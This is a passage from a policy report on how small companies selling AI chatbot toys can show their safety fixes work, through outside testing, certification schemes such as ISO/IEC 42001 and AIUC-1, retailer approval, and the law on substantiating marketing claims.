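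For a company that sells 500 toys, the same review would cost $30 per toy, so the objection to its cost is harder to answer. The company could pay for fewer test conversations and make a weaker claim. It could also share testers with other small firms, or make it safe for outsiders to test the toys uninvited.

Testers face legal risks. According to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*, some companies have used anti-hacking laws and civil suits to stop outsiders from gathering data about their systems. Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis needed only a Google account to open Bondu's administration panel, and Bondu responded by fixing the flaw. Another company might have called its lawyers, and that possibility might have kept a cautious researcher from looking for the flaw.

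In the Stanford article, the researcher Deborah Raji proposes legal protection for outside auditors, a national system for reporting incidents, and a board to certify auditors and set standards for them. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbors, which are rules that shield good-faith testers from legal action. They would protect only testers who follow established practices, so that calling an attack "research" wouldn't excuse it.

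A small deployer can offer outside testers some legal protection without waiting for a new law. The owl's maker could promise on its website not to sue anyone who tests an owl they own, stays out of other families' data and reports serious faults to the company before publishing them. The promise costs almost nothing and might attract testers the company could not afford to hire. It would not bind prosecutors or the model supplier, so the maker should also ask the supplier to permit the tests in writing.

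## Voluntary assurance schemes and what they cost a small company

A review of one toy owl convinces only people who read it and trust the reviewer, and most shoppers will do neither. An assurance scheme gives them a quicker way to judge by checking companies or products against a published standard and issuing a certificate, a seal or a report. Schemes differ greatly in what they check, and a logo on a box rarely makes clear what was checked.

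### Companies, products and test results

A management-system certificate covers how a company is run. An auditor checks whether the owl's maker has put someone in charge of safety, has a written procedure for complaints, and keeps records showing that staff follow it. The auditor may never talk to an owl, and a company with an excellent complaints procedure can still receive many complaints.

A product certificate covers the product itself, such as a talking plush owl. A tester checks a sample against a written requirement and passes or fails it. This works well for the owl's fabric, which will be the same in the next owl off the production line, but less well for its conversation, because the supplier can change the AI model the week after the certificate arrives. A product certificate for an AI toy therefore needs an early expiry date or frequent repeat tests.

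A test report gives only results, for example that the owl failed in none of 200 hour-long conversations. The reader has to decide whether that is good enough.

*Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) quotes a statement the robot maker Miko gave to Newsweek. Miko said that its robot beat leading general-purpose models on the company's own child-safety benchmarks, that it was "kidSAFE+ COPPA certified", and that PIRG's 2026 report had found its guardrails the most consistent. COPPA is the US law on children's online privacy, so the certificate concerns data. A certified robot could still suggest that a child jump from a roof, as Miko 3 did in Common Sense Media's tests. The benchmark claim included no figures, and general-purpose models are a weak comparison for a toy aimed at five-year-olds. PIRG's finding is the best evidence of the three, because PIRG tested the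 robot's conversation and Miko did not control the result.

### The main schemes

| Scheme | Subject | Examiner | Frequency | What the public sees | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's procedures for managing AI | A certification body that the company hires | Yearly visits, full audit every three years | The certificate and its scope | The company corrects the problem or can lose the certificate |
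| AIUC-1 | One AI agent and the controls around it | AIUC runs the tests; an auditor the company picks reviews the evidence | Yearly audit, tests every quarter | The certificate; a buyer can ask for more | No published procedure for a failed quarterly test |
| Singapore's pilot and sandbox | One application | A specialist testing firm | Once per project | Usually a case study | The company decides |
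| Singapore's starter kit | One application | The company, or a tester it hires | Whenever the company likes | Whatever the company publishes | The company decides |
| UK self-assessment tool | The company's procedures | The company | Whenever the company likes | Nothing, unless the company publishes it | The tool suggests improvements |

**ISO/IEC 42001.** ISO and IEC published this management-system standard in December 2023 for organizations of any size that develop or use AI. It requires a company to assess the risks of its AI systems, assign responsibility for those systems and monitor them. When something goes wrong, the company must follow much the same steps as a medical device maker: react, look for the cause, act on it if necessary and check whether the action worked.

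These steps are the useful part for the owl's maker. An auditor could pick an entry from the incident log, such as the matches near the stove, and ask to see how the company found the cause and what it did when the fault returned. But auditors work from samples, so they may never open that entry. If they do, they will check whether the company followed its procedure, but they will not retest the owl by playing 40 camping games with it. The certificate is therefore at most weak evidence that a particular fault was fixed. A buyer should also read the certificate's scope, because a company can certify just one department or product line.

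A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, followed in July 2025. It sets requirements for certification bodies' competence in AI and for how they plan audits, which should reduce the number of auditors who know little about language models. Under the standard, the company can still choose and pay its auditor, an arrangement that caused problems in Gujarat.

**AIUC-1** comes closer to a product certificate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also arranges insurance for AI products, launched it in 2025 for AI agents. Schellman, the first firm AIUC authorized to assess companies, describes a process of about four to eight weeks in *What is AIUC-1* (2026). AIUC looks for gaps in the company's safeguards and helps close them. It then attacks the agent with test scenarios, and an assessor reviews all the evidence. According to Sensiba, another assessor, the report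 from an assessment goes to AIUC, which issues the certificate.

The certificate lasts 12 months, and the company has to pass technical tests every quarter to keep it. Quarterly testing suits a product whose model can change between audits. But Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, a guide from a company that sells AI security testing, found no published procedure for a company that fails a quarterly test. It advises companies to ask their auditor. Buyers should ask too, because a certificate that stays valid for nine months after a failed test is much weaker evidence than one that lapses the next day.

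The tests draw on a library of more than 5,000 scenarios, including attempts to make an agent leak data or misuse its tools. Mindgard points out that many are variants of the same attack, and that the number matters less than whether the scenarios suit the agent. A library written for business software might contain no hour-long cooking game. The certificate would be good evidence about the owl's repair only if AIUC had included that game, its variants and some conversations as long as the original. AIUC also helps a company fix weaknesses before the final tests, so a pass shows that the product eventually met the standard. A buyer would also want to know how many faults were found before then, and what kind.

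Zeltser also points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company decides what counts as one and which one to certify. A toy maker could submit its English-language owl, which runs on one model, for certification and also sell a Spanish-language owl that runs on another. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

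Sources disagree about how much of the scheme a company can pass with documents alone. Zeltser writes that documents can satisfy some controls under the safety and society headings. Mindgard maintains that the safety heading requires real attacks on the live agent. Both could be right if the safety heading as a whole requires testing but some of its controls don't. A company with a talking toy should ask which safety controls don't require testing, because harmful replies fall under that heading.

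Zeltser's larger worry is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. He compares this to credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and whose ratings proved too generous before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that lenient certificates would lose them money on the insurance. Mindgard adds that AIUC reportedly works with a licensed insurer that pays the claims, while AIUC earns commission, part of which may depend on how few claims there are. If so, AIUC still has a reason to be strict, but a weaker one than an insurer that pays every claim itself.

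The scheme was growing in late 2026. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports a partnership with the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. In November, Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation as an assessor, and the financial software company BlackLine announced that it had earned the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). These companies sell to other companies. Mindgard considers the scheme realistic mainly for large businesses.

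**Singapore.** The government helps companies test their systems and has postponed the question of certificates. In 2025 its AI Verify Foundation and media regulator ran a pilot that paired 17 organizations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Each pair worked out which risks mattered for one real application and how to measure them. One of the lessons the organizers published was that testers should look inside an application as well as at its final answers. In the owl's case, a record of the messages to the model would have immediately revealed that the safety instructions were missing, whereas a tester who only talked to the toy might have needed dozens of conversations to suspect they were missing.

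A permanent sandbox followed the pilot in July 2025. Singapore also produced a starter kit for testing applications for common risks such as made-up facts, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to hostile prompts. AI Verify's testing software is free. These resources could give the owl's maker a competent test for the knife-drawer fault, which an ISO certificate would not, but they don't provide a seal for its box. Buyers would have to insist on seeing the results, because a company that did badly could withhold them.

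In November 2024 the British government published a draft of AI Management Essentials, a questionnaire for small and medium-sized firms that draws on ISO/IEC 42001 and other frameworks. A firm answers questions about its own procedures, such as whether it keeps a record of the AI systems it uses, and gets a rating and a list of suggested actions. It is a sensible checklist for a company that has never thought about how it manages AI. But since nobody outside the company checks the answers, a good rating adds little evidence beyond the company's own word.

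The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) favored building up the assurance profession before certifying products, starting with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for people who assess AI. It also promised an £11 million innovation fund. The government's website now marks the roadmap as a document of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, so a small company would be unwise to plan around its promises until a minister of the present government repeats them.

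### Whether schemes attract good companies

Even a scheme that checks very little might be useful if good companies were the ones that joined. Evidence from other industries suggests this depends on whether anyone checks the members and expels the bad ones.

TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, compared sites that carried the seal with other popular sites, using safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, which automatically tested sites for dangers such as spam and unwanted software. Among the certified sites, 5.4 percent were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of the rest, so the seal was a slight reason to trust a site less.

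The difference remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites, which counts against the explanation that sites with something to sell both want seals and send more spam. A stronger objection is that TRUSTe certified privacy practices while SiteAdvisor measured something broader, so a site could honor its privacy policy and still get a bad rating. Most shoppers probably didn't make that distinction when they saw the word "trust". Edelman also found that sites with a seal from the Better Business Bureau, which investigated applicants more closely, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

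In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised yearly review of certified sites more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care program had a similar weakness. American manufacturers set it up in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster had damaged the industry's reputation. Members promised to follow codes of environmental and safety practice, but in the early years nobody outside the industry checked that they did, and the association didn't expel members that fell short. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that plants had to report by law. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join, and after joining, members improved more slowly than non-members.

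Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later reached a harsher conclusion in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the program. Yet in a companion paper they found that membership cut accidents by about two thirds. An explosion is expensive for the plant that has it, while much of the harm from a slow leak falls on the neighbors. If that explains the difference, a toy company in a weak scheme might work hard on faults that cause scandals and neglect those that parents never notice.

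Stricter schemes have done better. Lenox and Nash's *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003) compared four trade associations' programs and found signs that a credible threat of expulsion kept more polluting companies from joining. Potoski and Prakash's *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005) examined ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that works much like ISO/IEC 42001 and requires outside audits. Among more than 3,000 American facilities, certified ones reduced emissions more than uncertified ones did, even after the researchers allowed for each facility's earlier record.

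This is the best argument for taking ISO/IEC 42001 seriously, because it shows that certifying procedures can go together with better results. However, those facilities also had to report their emissions to the government every year, so the manager of a certified plant would have had to explain any increase. Most companies that deploy AI publish no comparable figure, so a certified toy maker's safety performance could get worse without anyone outside noticing.

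### Amazon's approval for AI toys

By early December 2026, a retailer ran the most powerful assurance scheme for AI toys. *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop* (Verghese, 2026) describes a letter that more than 155 groups and experts sent to the heads of Amazon and eBay on November 23. The organizers, who included the campaign group Fairplay, had found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon in the United States and, in late October, nearly 30 in Britain, most of them from little-known sellers.

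The letter asked both companies to suspend listings of chatbot toys for children under 16 until independent testing showed they were safe. It also asked them to stop marketing chatbots to children as friends, correct contradictory age labels, warn earlier buyers and offer them refunds. The coalition wrote that "these products should be shown to be safe before they reach children," rather than withdrawn one at a time afterwards.

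That puts the burden of proof in a sensible place, but the letter included no pass mark. The coalition also wanted the tests to cover psychological and developmental harm, which could take years to appear. Without an agreed failure rate and study period, the demand amounts to a ban with no obvious end, which many of the signatories might be content with.

Amazon acted within days, and by December 2 it was "far along in the process of removing listings", according to the Fairplay press release quoted by Tangermann (2026) in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*. Amazon told reporters that brands selling AI toys "must be pre-approved and meet additional safety and privacy requirements". Its removals covered only the United States and Canada (Verghese, 2026, *Breaking News*), while eBay decided on December 4 to remove AI toys from its marketplaces worldwide.

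Amazon's criteria are known only in outline. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon removes AI toys from unapproved brands after safety tests*, reports that brands must offer an experience suitable for children, follow privacy laws, get parents' consent where the law requires it, and let parents control their child's activity and data. Arntz (2026), in *Sex, drugs, and knives*, also lists a screening process, standards for age-appropriate design, and safeguards such as content filters. TechSpot's *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses* reports that sellers of other products that need approval may have to carry extra liability insurance or submit their goods to third-party or ongoing testing. It isn't clear which of these, if any, Amazon will require for toys.

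Most of the known criteria concern features a toy must have: a filter, parental controls and a way to delete data. The Alilo bunny had filters, but they became less reliable as conversations went on, so the filter requirement alone would not have excluded it. "Suitable for children" is about the toy's behavior, but it means little until Amazon decides how to test it, for how long, and what failure rate to accept. The published criteria don't require a new test when the supplier changes the model.

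Rachel Franz of Fairplay told Newsweek that it "remains unclear" how Amazon will approve toys in future, and she wants Amazon to make the process public. Amazon has good reason to hide its test questions from sellers, but no good reason to hide how long the test conversations are, what counts as a failure or what the pass mark is.

Retailers also have trouble enforcing their own rules. Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026) summarizes a Guardian report about a plush bunny that Amazon had removed. According to the group Alliance 4 Children, the bunny was back 48 hours later under a different seller, and Amazon removed it again. Approval therefore has to cover the product and its software, not just a listing. Walmart told Newsweek that it blocks AI toys that don't meet its certification requirements, but its online store carried Contixo's plush cat until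 NBC News called. Either the cat met the requirements, Walmart's controls missed it, or Walmart introduced the controls after listing the cat.

Removal also penalizes companies regardless of whether their toys have improved. The brands that Fairplay counted as gone from Amazon included Alilo, whose bunny had failed two years in a row, and Miko, whose robot had improved in PIRG's tests. A company has little commercial reason to repair a toy well if the shop treats good and bad repairs the same. Amazon's approval process could restore that reason if it can distinguish between them.

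A certificate will soon be no help to the owl's maker in two large states. California will ban the sale of certain chatbot toys for children under 16 for four years from January 1, 2027, and New York will ban certain toys for children 12 and under for five years from February 22. Amazon has said it won't sell the toys in California once the law applies, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*.

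### Prices and staff time

Reliable prices are hard to find. AIUC-1 has no list price, and Mindgard says the price depends on how large the deployment is, which auditor the company chooses and how much needs fixing. Certification bodies for ISO/IEC 42001 also quote each customer individually. They charge largely by the number of days an audit takes, and audits of companies with few staff take fewer days.

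Preparing for an audit may cost a small company more than the auditor's fee. The *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (Renda et al., 2021), written for the European Commission, estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. Those figures are for a legal duty on high-risk systems under the planned AI Act, and a company with a dozen employees and one toy could surely manage with a simpler system. But even a quarter of the €193,000 would be a serious expense for a company that sells $1 million worth of toy owls.

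Staff time is easier to estimate. Suppose one employee spends half of an eight-week AIUC-1 assessment collecting evidence, and then half a week on each of four quarterly tests. That six weeks of work a year would be negligible in a company of 1,200 people, but it is about 4 percent of total staff time in a company of three. In the same six weeks, one person could hold 200 hour-long conversations with the owl and have a week left to start grading them.

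For one repaired fault, test conversations are usually better value than a certificate. The earlier estimate for an outside review of the owl, including grading and a report, was $15,000, compared with at least $300,000 for the lightest audit that Brundage and colleagues propose for advanced developers. Singapore's software and starter kit would reduce the preparation needed for an in-house test. A certificate is more worthwhile when many customers ask for the same assurance. A company that sells a clinical tool to 50 hospitals might have to answer 50 different questionnaires, and one certificate could spare it much of that work.

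### Whether strict standards favor large companies

Small companies often argue that demanding standards let large companies take over the market. Much of the cost of meeting a standard is fixed, so a seller of a million toys pays pennies per toy for a test that a seller of 500 could not afford. Large companies also have lawyers who can help write the standard. Customers would then lose the small companies' ideas and the competition they provide, and might not get safer products.

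Privacy law provides some evidence that regulation can favour large vendors over small ones. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology that more than 27,000 websites used before and after Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018. A week afterwards, sites were using 15 percent fewer outside vendors for European visitors. They dropped small vendors more readily than large ones, which made the market 17 percent more concentrated. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, the area that regulators watched most closely. The damage to small vendors may therefore be temporary where enforcement is light.

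Small companies could share the fixed costs. For example, twenty toy makers could each pay $7,500 toward a $150,000 set of test conversations. Child psychologists would write the conversations, and an independent body would keep some of them hidden. No small company could afford a set that good on its own. The toys would still differ in their languages, memory and characters, so each company would have to add some tests of its own. Companies might also resist paying for a test that could embarrass them, so a retailer or regulator would probably have to require it.

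Model suppliers could also take on more of the duty. A supplier that tested its model once in long conversations with simulated children could spread the cost over every toy built on it. Suppliers already have rules but have tended to enforce them late. According to OPB, OpenAI suspended FoloToy only after PIRG reported on Kumma. A supplier could instead require evidence of testing before allowing its model in a children's product, give notice before changing the model, and keep old versions available for retests.

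This would not cover the toy's own filters or its speech recognition, which the supplier never sees. It could also lead suppliers to refuse small customers altogether, because the few hundred dollars a month a supplier earns from a toy company might not be worth the legal risk. A duty to test the model and disclose the results would be less likely to have that effect than liability for everything a customer builds.

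The most common proposal is to scale requirements to the harm a product could do, regardless of the company's size. A tool that suggests drug doses would need far more evidence than one that writes party invitations, even if a two-person company made the first and a large company made the second. Europe's AI Act partly follows this principle. Its duties depend mainly on how a system is used, but the bodies that assess high-risk systems must charge small companies lower fees. It seems right to reduce the fees for small companies without reducing the evidence required.

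Deciding whether to measure harm per user or in total is harder. If a toy owl fails in 1 percent of conversations, a company with 100 conversations a day will cause one failure a day, and a company with 100,000 will cause 1,000. A regulator concerned with the total would demand less of the small company. But a child who talks to either company's owl once a day has the same 26 percent chance of hearing a bad reply within a month (1 − 0.99^30), and the child's parents have no reason to accept a greater risk because few other families bought the toy. A fair rule would probably set the same maximum failure rate for every toy sold to children of a given age, and require larger tests and closer monitoring as sales grow.

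## The law on marketing claims and on statements that a fault is cured

No law yet sets a maximum failure rate for AI toys, but any company that advertises one is already subject to the law on marketing claims. In the United States, the central requirement of that law is substantiation, which means an advertiser must have evidence for a factual claim before making it.

### How the US rule works

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Under its policy statement on claims without evidence (FTC, 1984), a company breaks the law if it makes an objective claim about a product without a reasonable basis, even if the claim later turns out to be true. The claim implies that the company has such a basis, and customers would rely on the claim less if they knew the company had none.

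Suppose a toy company writes, "After rigorous testing, our bear is safe for children." The FTC would first ask how a reasonable parent would understand this. Because the bear talks, a parent would probably take "safe" to cover its conversation as well as its materials, and expect it not to discuss sex or tell a child where to find matches. The sentence also implies that the tests resembled the way children play and covered the version on sale. The company needs evidence for these implied claims as well as the express ones, but not for far-fetched readings, such as that no child could ever trip over the bear.

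The company must have its evidence before it makes the claim. If it posts the claim on Monday and finishes its tests on Thursday, it has broken the rule, no matter how well the bear did in them.

The opening words, "After rigorous testing", raise the standard. When an advertiser refers to its evidence, as in "tests prove" or "studies show", the FTC expects it to have at least the support it advertises. Parents would take "rigorous testing" to mean that demanding tests took place, so an engineer's afternoon of one-minute chats would not be enough.

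If the company wrote only "Our bear is safe for children", the FTC would weigh six factors to decide how much evidence the company needed. Lawyers call them the Pfizer factors, after a 1972 case about advertisements for a sunburn remedy.

| Factor | Applied to the bear |
|---|---|
| Type of claim | Parents can't check a safety claim in the shop, so they depend on the company |
| Product | Small children use it, often with no adult listening |
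| Consequences if the claim is false | A child could find the matches and be burned |
| Benefits if the claim is true | Parents could pick out a safer toy, which is a reason not to demand impossible proof |
| Cost of the evidence | About $15,000 for an outside review, on the earlier estimate for the owl |
| What experts consider reasonable | Unsettled, though most testers would probably want long conversations |

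These factors don't set a required number of test conversations. Most of them favor strong evidence, and the cost is moderate for all but the smallest sellers. Even 200 hour-long conversations without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.5 percent, which is hard to reconcile with an unqualified "safe". The company could more easily defend the statement "In 200 hour-long test conversations, the bear never told a child where to find dangerous objects."

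A claim that a fault is fixed is also an objective claim, so a company needs its retest results before it announces the repair. The FTC may consider later tests when it decides whether to bring a case, how good the earlier evidence was or how strict an order should be, but they can't make up for a lack of evidence when the company made the claim. If the FTC alleges that a claim is false, however, it doesn't matter when the evidence appeared. A consumer group's tests could help prove such a case months later, provided they covered the version the company had described.

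A certificate doesn't settle the matter either. The FTC makes its own judgment and doesn't automatically accept the approval of a self-regulatory body.

The doctrine leaves a large gap for buyers because the company must hold the evidence but doesn't have to publish it or send it to a parent who asks. The FTC requests evidence privately and expects to reveal few of these investigations before they end. Texas's agreement with Pieces went further by requiring either disclosure or an outside audit.

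### IntelliVision

Two FTC orders show what the agency accepts as evidence for claims about AI. IntelliVision sold facial recognition software that it advertised as free of gender and racial bias. The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this claim and for its claim that the software's accuracy was among the highest on the market. The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision had trained the software on fewer faces than the millions it advertised, and could not support its promise that no photo or video could fool the software. The FTC announced the complaint in December 2024 and approved the final order settling it in January 2025 by a vote of 5–0.

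The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars IntelliVision from making claims about the software's effectiveness, accuracy or lack of bias unless it already has "competent and reliable testing" to support them. Such testing must draw on the expertise of professionals in the field, be conducted and evaluated objectively by qualified people, and use a method that experts generally accept as accurate and reliable.

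The company must also document its tests in detail. Most of the items have an obvious counterpart for a talking bear:

| IntelliVision must record | A toy company could record |
|---|---|
| Dates and results of all tests | Every round, including those the bear failed |
| The method | Settings, length of conversations and definition of failure |
| Number and source of images, and of the different people in them | Number of conversations, and of the different scenarios behind them |
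| How it altered images to create new angles or lighting | How it reworded scenarios to create variants |
| Any information collected on demographics and skin tone | The ages, languages and accents that testers imitated |
| Anything that explains, qualifies or contradicts the results | Disputed grades, failed retests and parents' complaints |

Counting people separately from images matters because ten thousand pictures of 50 people are weak evidence about everyone else. Counting scenarios separately from conversations matters for the same reason.

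IntelliVision must keep the material it relied on for a claim, and any evidence it has that calls the claim into question, including complaints, for five years after it last makes the claim. Under a similar order, a toy company that tested its bear five times and advertised the only pass would have to keep records of the four failures. It would not have to publish them, but it would have to give them to the FTC within ten days of a written request. FTC staff may also pose as customers to check on IntelliVision. The IntelliVision order normally lasts 20 years.

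One provision would help a small deployer that relies on someone else's tests. If IntelliVision uses competent third-party testing and can't reasonably get all the paperwork, it may keep whatever is reasonably available. A toy maker could keep a supplier's test report on similar terms. But the report would support claims only about the model, so the maker would still need tests of the toy itself.

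### Workado

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. In April 2025, the FTC alleged that independent testing had found the tool 53 percent accurate on general-purpose text. At those rates, an editor who used it on 1,000 blog posts would have expected about 20 wrong answers and received about 470.

The gap probably came from the kinds of text involved. Workado claimed it had developed the tool using a wide range of texts, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model could effectively classify only academic writing. A high score on student essays would not have supported a claim about text in general.

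In August 2025, after considering two public comments, the FTC voted 3–0 to finalize its order against Workado. The company may make claims about how well its detection products work only if the claims are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and send the FTC four yearly compliance reports. The email is useful because it can reach people who relied on a bad claim, who seldom read the FTC's website.

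Both orders are consent orders, which the companies agreed to in settlements. IntelliVision neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and companies that settle this way generally admit no liability. Each order binds only the named company, its successors and people acting with it. A toy maker the FTC has never contacted has no duty under either order to keep its failed tests, though its lawyer could sensibly use the IntelliVision list as a guide to what the agency would want.

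A final order also exposes a company to fines of up to $53,088 for each violation of the order. The FTC usually can't fine a company for its first deceptive claim.

### FTC policy since 2025

Federal policy has become friendlier to AI companies, but the rule on evidence remains in place so far. In July 2025 the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review its orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel those that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December the agency set aside its order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. The order had barred Rytr from offering any service for generating customer reviews, because users might post fake ones. The FTC concluded that the original complaint had not described a violation, since it didn't allege that Rytr itself had deceived anyone or had reason to know that its users would.

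The Rytr case was about what customers might do with a product, while the Workado case was about what a company had said about its product. The FTC approved the Workado order a month after the Action Plan appeared, so it evidently didn't consider a demand for evidence an undue burden. In *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, the lawyer DiResta (2026) calls this a "dual approach", with less enforcement against AI tools themselves and continued enforcement against deception. One of his examples is Active Listening, an advertising service whose sellers claimed that it picked up conversations through people's smart devices. According to the FTC, the service consisted of resold email lists. None of the recent cases he describes is about a claim that a chatbot was safe for children.

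On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) traces it to an executive order directing the agency to explain how federal law applies when developers alter a model's outputs to satisfy state laws. Most of the proposal concerns companies that steer their systems toward undisclosed aims. But according to DiResta, under the proposal a company may also be deceptive if it misrepresents how likely its system is to give inaccurate outputs. The proposal would therefore cover a deployer's published error rate, though a wrong answer alone would not necessarily be a violation.

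The proposal addresses designs that go against what users reasonably expect, so it should not count against a toy owl that refuses to tell a child where the matches are. The owl withholds accurate information on purpose, but parents expect that from a toy.

In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object that the government may not act as the arbiter of truth. They want the FTC to focus on protecting consumers. The comment period closed on July 31, and Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) lists processing the responses as the next stage. The FTC appears not to have issued a final version by early December.

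The FTC is also studying the safety of AI companion products. In September 2025 it sent compulsory questions to seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta but no toy maker. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) requires each company to report what it has told users about its products' reliability, limitations and risks, and how it tested each version before release. The company must also report which safeguards it considered or tested after release, the test results, which safeguards it adopted or removed, and why it rejected the others. A buyer would want almost the same information from FoloToy or Alilo. But the answers go to the FTC, which reports confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form, and such a study doesn't have to lead to a case.

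A year later the agency opened a separate investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). It issued subpoenas in October, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports. These AI companies supply models to many small deployers, but the investigation doesn't test any toy company's claims.

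Two senators have asked the FTC to do that. In a letter of March 12, 2026, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand called toy makers' claims "largely unsubstantiated" and therefore potentially deceptive, and urged the FTC to investigate and to seek injunctions against deceptive marketing. Some of their examples would be easier to pursue than others. The FTC could ask a company for evidence that a toy improves "creativity and critical thinking", and "a safe, gentle friend" at least contains a claim about safety, but an advertisement for "daily love" contains much less that the FTC could test. No FTC case over the safety claims of an AI toy appears to have followed by early December.

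### Texas's 60 days to cure

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149) lets a company avoid a lawsuit by stating that it has cured a violation. The act took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to developers and deployers of any size that do business in the state. Only the attorney general can sue under it. He must first notify the company in writing of the provisions he thinks it has violated, and then wait 60 days.

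He can't sue at all if, within that time, the company cures the violation and sends him a written statement. The statement must confirm that the company has cured the violation, supplied documents showing "the manner in which the person cured the violation", and changed its internal policies as needed to prevent another.

"Manner" is a weak word here. Suppose the law covered the owl's directions to the knife drawer. The owl's maker could submit the new server code, the installation date and a policy of having an engineer check the instructions every month. These documents would show what the company changed, but not that the owl had stopped giving directions. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), the chapter of the business code that contains these rules, doesn't require a retest, a failure rate, an outside reviewer or a later report if the fault returns.

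The attorney general can get better evidence after a consumer complains through his website. He can then demand that the company disclose the measures it uses to evaluate its system, the system's known limitations, how it monitors the system after release, and any other documents he reasonably needs. He could ask for test results in the same way, and sue if he concluded that the violation continued.

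A written statement that a fault is cured is more informative than a press release because the company faces a penalty if the statement is false. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a breach of the statement or for a violation that the court considers curable. A company might earn more than that by keeping a toy on sale through December. The penalty for a continued violation is a stronger deterrent, at $2,000 to $40,000 a day, or at least $60,000 over 30 days.

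The law also protects a defendant from liability for a violation that it discovers through testing, including red-teaming, or through feedback from others. This removes one reason to avoid testing. Read literally, though, the defense doesn't require the defendant to fix what it found.

The cure process would rarely apply to a toy. Ferraro and Saber (2025) point out in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* that the law prohibits only a few intentional harms. For example, a company violates it by deploying a system intended to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, but hardly any toy maker has that intent. An accidental fault like Kumma's falls outside the law. Texas could still use its older law on deceptive trade practices against a false safety claim, as it did with Pieces.

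Other states could improve on the Texas model at little expense. Its sixty-day cure period is long enough for a deployer to run 200 hour-long conversations and monitor the incident log for a month. A state could require the deployer to submit both sets of results with the written statement, and a second report six months later.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain's advertising code works much like the FTC's rule. A marketer must hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them, and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) may treat a claim as misleading if the evidence is inadequate. The ASA is funded by the industry and can't fine anyone, but it can tell a company to withdraw an advertisement. Its published rulings usually describe the company's evidence and explain why it was or wasn't enough, so a British parent can sometimes learn what evidence a company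 had for a claim.

Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies for misleading consumers without going to court first. The maximum fine is £300,000 or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the risk is serious even for a very small company. But the authority's first investigations under these powers were about online pricing, and the official response to AI toys has mostly concerned their safety. Mortimer (2026) reports in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* that at least 28 AI chatbot toys were on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing.

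The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading claims in general. National courts and authorities must be able to demand evidence for a factual claim when appropriate, and to treat the claim as inaccurate if the company doesn't supply enough. The company therefore can't wait for someone to prove its toy unsafe. The directive also bans displaying a quality mark without authorization, but its original version did not stop a company from inventing its own seal.

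The EU has adopted stricter rules for environmental claims. A 2024 directive, due to apply from September 27, 2026, bans vague terms such as "environmentally friendly" unless the seller can demonstrate recognized excellent environmental performance. It also bans environmental claims about a whole product that are true of only part of it. A seller who makes a claim about future environmental performance must publish a detailed plan with measurable targets and have an independent expert check progress regularly.

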